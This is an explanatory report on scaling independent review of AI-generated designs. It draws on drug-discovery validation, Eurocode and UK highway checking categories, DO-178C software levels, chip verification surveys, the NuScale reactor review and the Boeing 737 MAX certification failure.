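A biologist should check the target first, because a mistake about it can go undetected until phase 2 trials. The most useful evidence comes from people, such as a finding that patients whose target protein is naturally less active have milder disease. A high docking score is not evidence that the target is right.

A specialist in computational chemistry should then ask whether the scoring method has worked on similar molecules. Four common datasets used to predict how the body handles a drug share only 0.1% of their compounds, according to This Week in Cheminformatics' *thirty three*. A program that combines predictions from all four may therefore be reliable for one property of a molecule and unreliable for another. Successful predictions made before an experiment are stronger evidence than scores on old data, and *A Risk-Tiered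 Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* puts the two in separate tiers.

The specialist can also look for predictions that rest on a coincidence. Bender and colleagues describe a model of bitter taste that relied on sugar rings in the molecules. Natural products often contain sugar rings and are often bitter, so the rings predicted bitterness in the data without explaining it. A chemist could spot this mistake at once, but the same problem is often much harder to see.

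A chemist should check that somebody can make the exact molecule the AI system proposed. In the tests of 45 designed molecules and related ones, molecules that differed more from the original design were less likely to work. As with a replication, the company should also write down before the first assay which result would count as a failure.

Generating another candidate costs only about $5,000, so a review at this stage can be worthwhile even if it rejects many candidates that would have become drugs. Suppose experts spend 20 hours on each candidate, at $100 an hour, and keep half of those that would have become drugs and a quarter of the rest. In the example above, the company would have to generate twice as many candidates, but generation and review together would cost less than $900,000 per approved drug. The total cost would fall from $883 million to about $507 million. Rejecting half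 of the candidates that would have worked would be much harder to accept for a disease with only one promising candidate.

It is uncertain whether experts can sort candidates that well. When people picked by eye from the best-scoring molecules for the dopamine receptor, their picks were more potent, but the share that worked at all did not improve. A company can test its own experts by adding some molecules they rejected to the next batch of assays, without telling the laboratory which ones they are.

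## Checking engineering designs

Engineering already has written rules for how closely to check a design. Like the budget model, these rules depend mainly on what would happen if the design failed, and very little on what it cost to produce. They also cover who should do the checking, which the budget model does not.

### Levels for buildings and bridges

The Eurocodes are the European standards for designing buildings and civil engineering works. One of them, EN 1990, contains the principles on which the others rely. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Eurocodes* (2022), Annex B of EN 1990 lets a designer choose between levels of reliability and gives guidance on reaching them. In BSI's *EN 1990:2002* (2002), the British edition, the annex links the consequences of a failure to three design supervision levels:

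| Consequences of failure | Example | Supervision level | Who checks the design | Target chance of failure over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Concert hall | 3 | A different organization | About 1 in 117,000 |
| Medium | Homes and offices | 2 | Other people in the same organization | About 1 in 14,000 |
| Low | Farm storage building | 1 | The designer | About 1 in 2,100 |

The targets allow for unusual loads and weak materials but not for an engineer's mistakes, so the annex also covers supervision. Later editions have revised the annex. The current British edition is BSI's *EN 1990-1:2023+A1:2026* (2026).

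Britain has separate rules for highway structures. Designing Buildings' *Design and Check Certificates* traces them to the 1970s, when the government reacted to bridge failures around the world by requiring independent approval of nearly all road structures. National Highways' *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025), an edition that the agency has since superseded, has four categories:

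| Category | Typical structures | Who checks the design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Single span under 5 meters | Another engineer, who may belong to the design team |
| 1 | Single span of 5 to 20 meters, without a sharp skew | Another engineer, who may belong to the design team |
| 2 | Anything outside the other categories | A separate team, which may belong to the same organization |
| 3 | Span over 50 meters, novel design, or critical parts that are hard to inspect | A separate organization, which the approving authority has to accept |

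No category lets designers check their own work, although the lowest Eurocode level does. A structure's category depends on the consequences of failure, the complexity of the design and the structure's lifetime cost. If a simple structure will cost more than £0.5 million to build, the designer must submit a report on the alternatives, but this doesn't change who checks the design.

The checker also has to build a separate model of the structure without seeing the designer's calculation sheets, although the checker and designer may compare results as they go. A checker who only read the designer's calculations could easily accept a wrong assumption in them.

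### Levels for aircraft software

Aviation regulators accept a standard called DO-178C as a way to show that aircraft software is safe. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* describes its contents as objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and evidence that the developer has done so. Before any of this applies, engineers assess how much harm a software failure could do to the aircraft, and this decides the level. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* gives these counts:

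| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains that "with independence" means someone who did not produce an item must verify it. Some other published counts list three fewer objectives that must be met with independence at each level from A to D.

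The total number of objectives more than doubles from level D to level C. It rises by only nine from C to A, but the number with independence quadruples. Developers of the most dangerous software do many of the same checks as developers at level C, but must give far more of them to other people. Testing also gets stricter. Tests at level C must run every statement in the program, and those at level A must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

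### What chip companies spend

A fault in a manufactured chip is expensive to correct, so chip companies spend heavily on verification, which means checking a design before sending it to the factory. Siemens and Wilson Research Group surveyed 604 people on chip projects for Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study*, which found that verification took roughly half of project time.

Even so, most designs need more than one attempt. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of people working on custom chips reported that the first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Each new version can cost millions of dollars and add months of delay.

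The 5% figure is consistent with verification that finds almost every fault. If a design starts with 1,000 faults and verification has a 99.7% chance of finding each one, the chance that it finds all of them is still only 5%. Similarly, a check that is excellent at finding individual errors can still let a faulty AI-generated design through if the design is large.

Siemens sells verification tools, and many participants work on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the most complex chips. The survey also can't establish why the success rate fell, though Siemens suggests that more failures now come from how hardware, software, power and security features interact.

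AI already does some of the checking. In Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants reported using it beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated into their work. Participants mostly use it to trace the causes of failures, write tests and measure how much of a design the tests cover. When the same model writes a circuit and its tests, it may misread the specification the same way in both.

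### NuScale's reactor and its regulator

Some figures are available for both the effort of designing a nuclear reactor and the effort of checking the design. NuScale, an American company, designed a small reactor cooled by natural circulation. It applied for certification at the end of 2016, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) completed its technical review in August 2020. NuScale says it spent over $500 million and 2 million hours of labor on the information needed for the application.

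The NRC charges applicants for its reviewers' time. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), a think tank that supports new reactors, estimated NuScale's total fees at $70 million. NuScale reports that the first of the review's six phases took 115,000 hours. NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) doesn't give a total for all six phases, but six completed design certifications took an average of 179,395 staff hours each.

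| Measure | NuScale | NRC | NRC as a share of NuScale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $500 million | $70 million | 14% |
| Hours, first phase of the review only | 2 million | 115,000 | 6% |
| Hours, if the whole review was average | 2 million | 179,395 | 9% |

Fees for large reactors were similar, at $50 million to $75 million, according to NRC's *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015). If designing and licensing a reactor costs $1 billion to $2 billion, the fees are 2.5% to 7.5% of the total.

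These shares understate how much checking took place, because designers do much of their own testing and analysis before the regulator's review. NuScale made more than 2 million pages of supporting information available for audits. If the review took the average number of hours, reviewers reading every page would have had about five minutes for each and no time for anything else, so they had to choose what to examine.

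The review led to changes in the design. NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) describes 29 especially difficult issues. NuScale had not finished testing some emergency cooling valves when it applied, and tests during the review led to many changes. Another issue was boron, which is dissolved in the cooling water and helps keep the reactor shut down. Emergency cooling could spread the boron unevenly, which might allow the nuclear chain reaction to restart.

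The NRC also concluded that it had put too much effort into some low-risk topics. This happened because it had divided the application among many specialists, some of whom did not know how much their part mattered to the safety of the whole reactor. An organization can do the right amount of checking overall and still miss a serious fault if its experts concentrate on the wrong parts.

A second review can be much quicker when it builds on the first. NuScale later submitted a more powerful version of its reactor, and the NRC approved it in May 2025, 22 months after accepting the application. The review of the original design had taken about 41 months.

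An applicant's fees can also change when the work stays the same. From October 2025, designers of advanced reactors pay $148 an hour instead of $318, according to the NRC (2025). This reduces the bill for a review of average length from $57 million to $27 million. In 2026 the NRC also proposed capping the fees for each type of application. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Public Comment on NRC's Fee Schedules* (2026) objected that staff would hesitate to do work that might exceed the cap, and might reject applications that looked likely to exceed it. The group also said that reforms were already reducing review times dramatically, so the historical averages may overstate how much time the next review will take.

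### Simulation, proof and physical tests

Engineers combine several kinds of check because each misses different faults. The cheapest is usually simulation, which means running a computer model of the design under chosen conditions. Each additional run costs little. But simulation can't reveal a fault that appears only under conditions nobody tried, or that depends on something missing from the model.

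Intel's Pentium processor shows how rare such conditions can be. In 1994 a mathematician discovered that the chip got some divisions slightly wrong. The fault affected about one in 9 billion random divisions, so a tester would have had to run 27 billion to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million.

Formal methods can find faults this rare. A program tries to prove that a circuit has a stated property for every possible input. Testing every pair of 64-bit numbers at a billion pairs a second would take about 10²² years, but a proof covers them all. However, specialists have to write the properties, and the computation can grow very quickly with the size of the circuit, so companies often reserve this method for critical blocks. The method also misses any requirement that nobody wrote down, just as Lean can verify a proof of the wrong theorem.

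A prototype is usually the last and most expensive check, but it is subject to physical effects that the engineers forgot to model. NuScale's valve tests had this advantage. However, engineers can afford only a few prototypes and can't test them for long. A girder that holds its load for a day may still crack after thirty years of traffic.

A design can pass all the early checks and still fail. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes how a finished product may fail when its parts interact under real operating conditions, even when every block of the chip is correct, the formal properties hold and the software starts up on an emulator (hardware that imitates the chip).

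### A bridge girder designed by AI

Suppose the freight company needs a bridge with a straight 18-meter span to connect its depot to a major road. An AI system uses $5,000 of computation to propose a steel girder with an irregular lattice shape that nobody has used before. It would save $25,000 worth of steel. The costs are invented, but the categories come from the British highway rules.

A bridge of this size with ordinary girders would be in category 1, and another engineer on the design team could check it for perhaps $4,000. The new girder puts the bridge in category 3, because a single novel feature is enough. The checks would then go as follows:

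1. A qualified engineer takes responsibility for the design, since an AI system can't sign the certificates.
2. The engineer and the checker sign a document that sets out the loads, the standards and the methods of analysis. The highway authority has to agree to it.
3. A separate firm builds its own model of the bridge and analyzes it, for $30,000.
4. A laboratory loads a full-size girder until it breaks, for $45,000. The category doesn't automatically require this test, but EN 1990 allows engineers to support a design with testing, and an unfamiliar shape is a good reason to do so.
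5. If the design later departs from the signed document, the approval is no longer valid and the authority has to agree to a revision.
6. The public can use the bridge only after the authority has accepted a certificate that the builders followed the design.

The checks in steps 3 and 4 cost $75,000, fifteen times as much as the computation. This is $71,000 more than the check of an ordinary bridge, so the company would lose money if it used the new girder only once. If it could reuse the analysis and the test for identical bridges, it would start to save money with the third bridge.

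The company should therefore state the checking category in its instructions to the AI system. A girder that saves only $10,000 but meets existing standards would be a better choice for a single bridge.

### How the Boeing 737 MAX passed its checks

A checking level can't protect people if engineers misjudge the consequences of a failure. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

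The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. It delegated most of the MAX's certification work to Boeing, eventually including MCAS. Boeing originally designed MCAS to act only at high speed and to move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. The new version could act on the reading of a single sensor.

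The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing this change. FAA flight test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training did not. The FAA had also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would quickly recognize and correct the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested this assumption by simulating the tail's movement, but not the sensor failure behind it, which would also set off several other alerts. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, a delay the company judged would be catastrophic. A congressional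 committee found that Boeing had not shared this result with the FAA.

MCAS worked as specified, so better testing of the software against its specification would not have prevented the crashes. The mistakes were in the specification and in the judgment about how pilots would react. Under a rule British highway engineers use, a departure from the agreed document cancels the approval. This is a partial safeguard, because it works only if somebody reports the change.

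The risk may be greater with AI agents, which can revise a design hundreds of times in a night. A buyer should list the assumptions used to set the level of checking and have a program compare each new version of the design with that list. Somebody other than the producer should then decide whether any change requires a higher level.

### What AI systems have designed so far

AI-generated designs range from small changes that a computer can check completely to whole products that need physical tests. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips. The company checked that the simplified circuit still worked and added it to a future chip. Such a change takes little work to check because engineers can compare it with a circuit they already trust.

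A whole processor is harder to check. In early 2026 the start-up Verkor reported that its AI agent had designed one in 12 hours from a 219-word specification. The company compared the processor's behavior in simulation with a standard reference program, but did not manufacture the chip. The layout used an academic model of a manufacturing process, so a working chip would have needed more design and checking.

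Two other companies tested physical products. Quilter reported in late 2025 that its software had laid out the circuit boards for a small computer with 843 components. The work took less than 40 hours of human labor, compared with an estimated more than 400 hours by hand, and the computer started on the first attempt. In 2024 LEAP 71 test-fired a 3D-printed rocket engine that its software had designed in about two weeks. LEAP 71's software uses rules and physics written by engineers, so its designs are easier to explain than those of a neural network. Both products passed their first physical test, but a successful start or a short firing is weak evidence of how long a product will last. All three companies were also promoting their own software.

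Researchers led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton have used AI to design radio chips in hours instead of weeks. They manufactured and measured several, and these performed well. The circuits look almost random, and Sengupta has said people can't really understand them. The system also produces designs that don't work, so engineers still have to review and correct its output.

In nuclear power, AI has so far mostly helped to write documents. In July 2025 Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory announced a system that drafts the engineering and safety reports for a license application, which people then check and refine. NuScale has adopted an AI platform, Everstar's Gordian, to speed up the deployment of its reactors. Such tools could make the regulator seem far more demanding even if its reviews took no more hours than before. If they had cut NuScale's 2 million hours of preparation by 90%,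 an average NRC review would have taken 90% as many hours as the preparation instead of 9%.

### Whether the existing levels are enough

There is a good case for using the existing levels unchanged. They depend on what happens if a design fails, which is the same whoever designed it. A category 3 checker builds a separate model from the drawings and doesn't need to know how the designer arrived at them. Engineers also regularly assess old bridges whose designers died long ago. Human designers already rely on software, and under the highway rules they are responsible for making sure that every program they use is accurate and suitable for the job. The same rule could cover an AI system.

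One argument against applying these rules to AI designs is that they rely on a competent human designer. UNI's *Scope of FprEN 1990* includes the assumption that suitably qualified and experienced people design the structure. Designers check their own work at the lowest Eurocode level, but an AI system that checked its own design could repeat its mistake. Reviewers also depend on being able to question the designer. NuScale answered about 70% of the NRC's written questions on its application within the 60-day target, and many of the late answers concerned the hardest issues. An AI system can produce a fluent answer at once, but that answer may not give the real reason for a design choice. Old bridges are also a poor comparison for a new design, because they have already carried traffic for decades.

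The existing levels of checking seem adequate for designs with the most serious consequences, where independent analysis and physical tests can expose a fault that nobody could explain. They are weaker for minor designs. A sensible rule would ban self-checking for AI-generated designs and treat a design as novel if the engineer who signs for it can't explain why it works.

The levels also apply to one structure at a time. Suppose an AI system designs 1,000 small culverts to carry streams under roads, and each failure would cost $50,000. Each culvert would be in category 0, so a single engineer could check it. But if the system made the same mistake in all of them, the total loss could reach $50 million. The highway authority should have a separate organization check the method behind all 1,000 designs, as it would for a major bridge.
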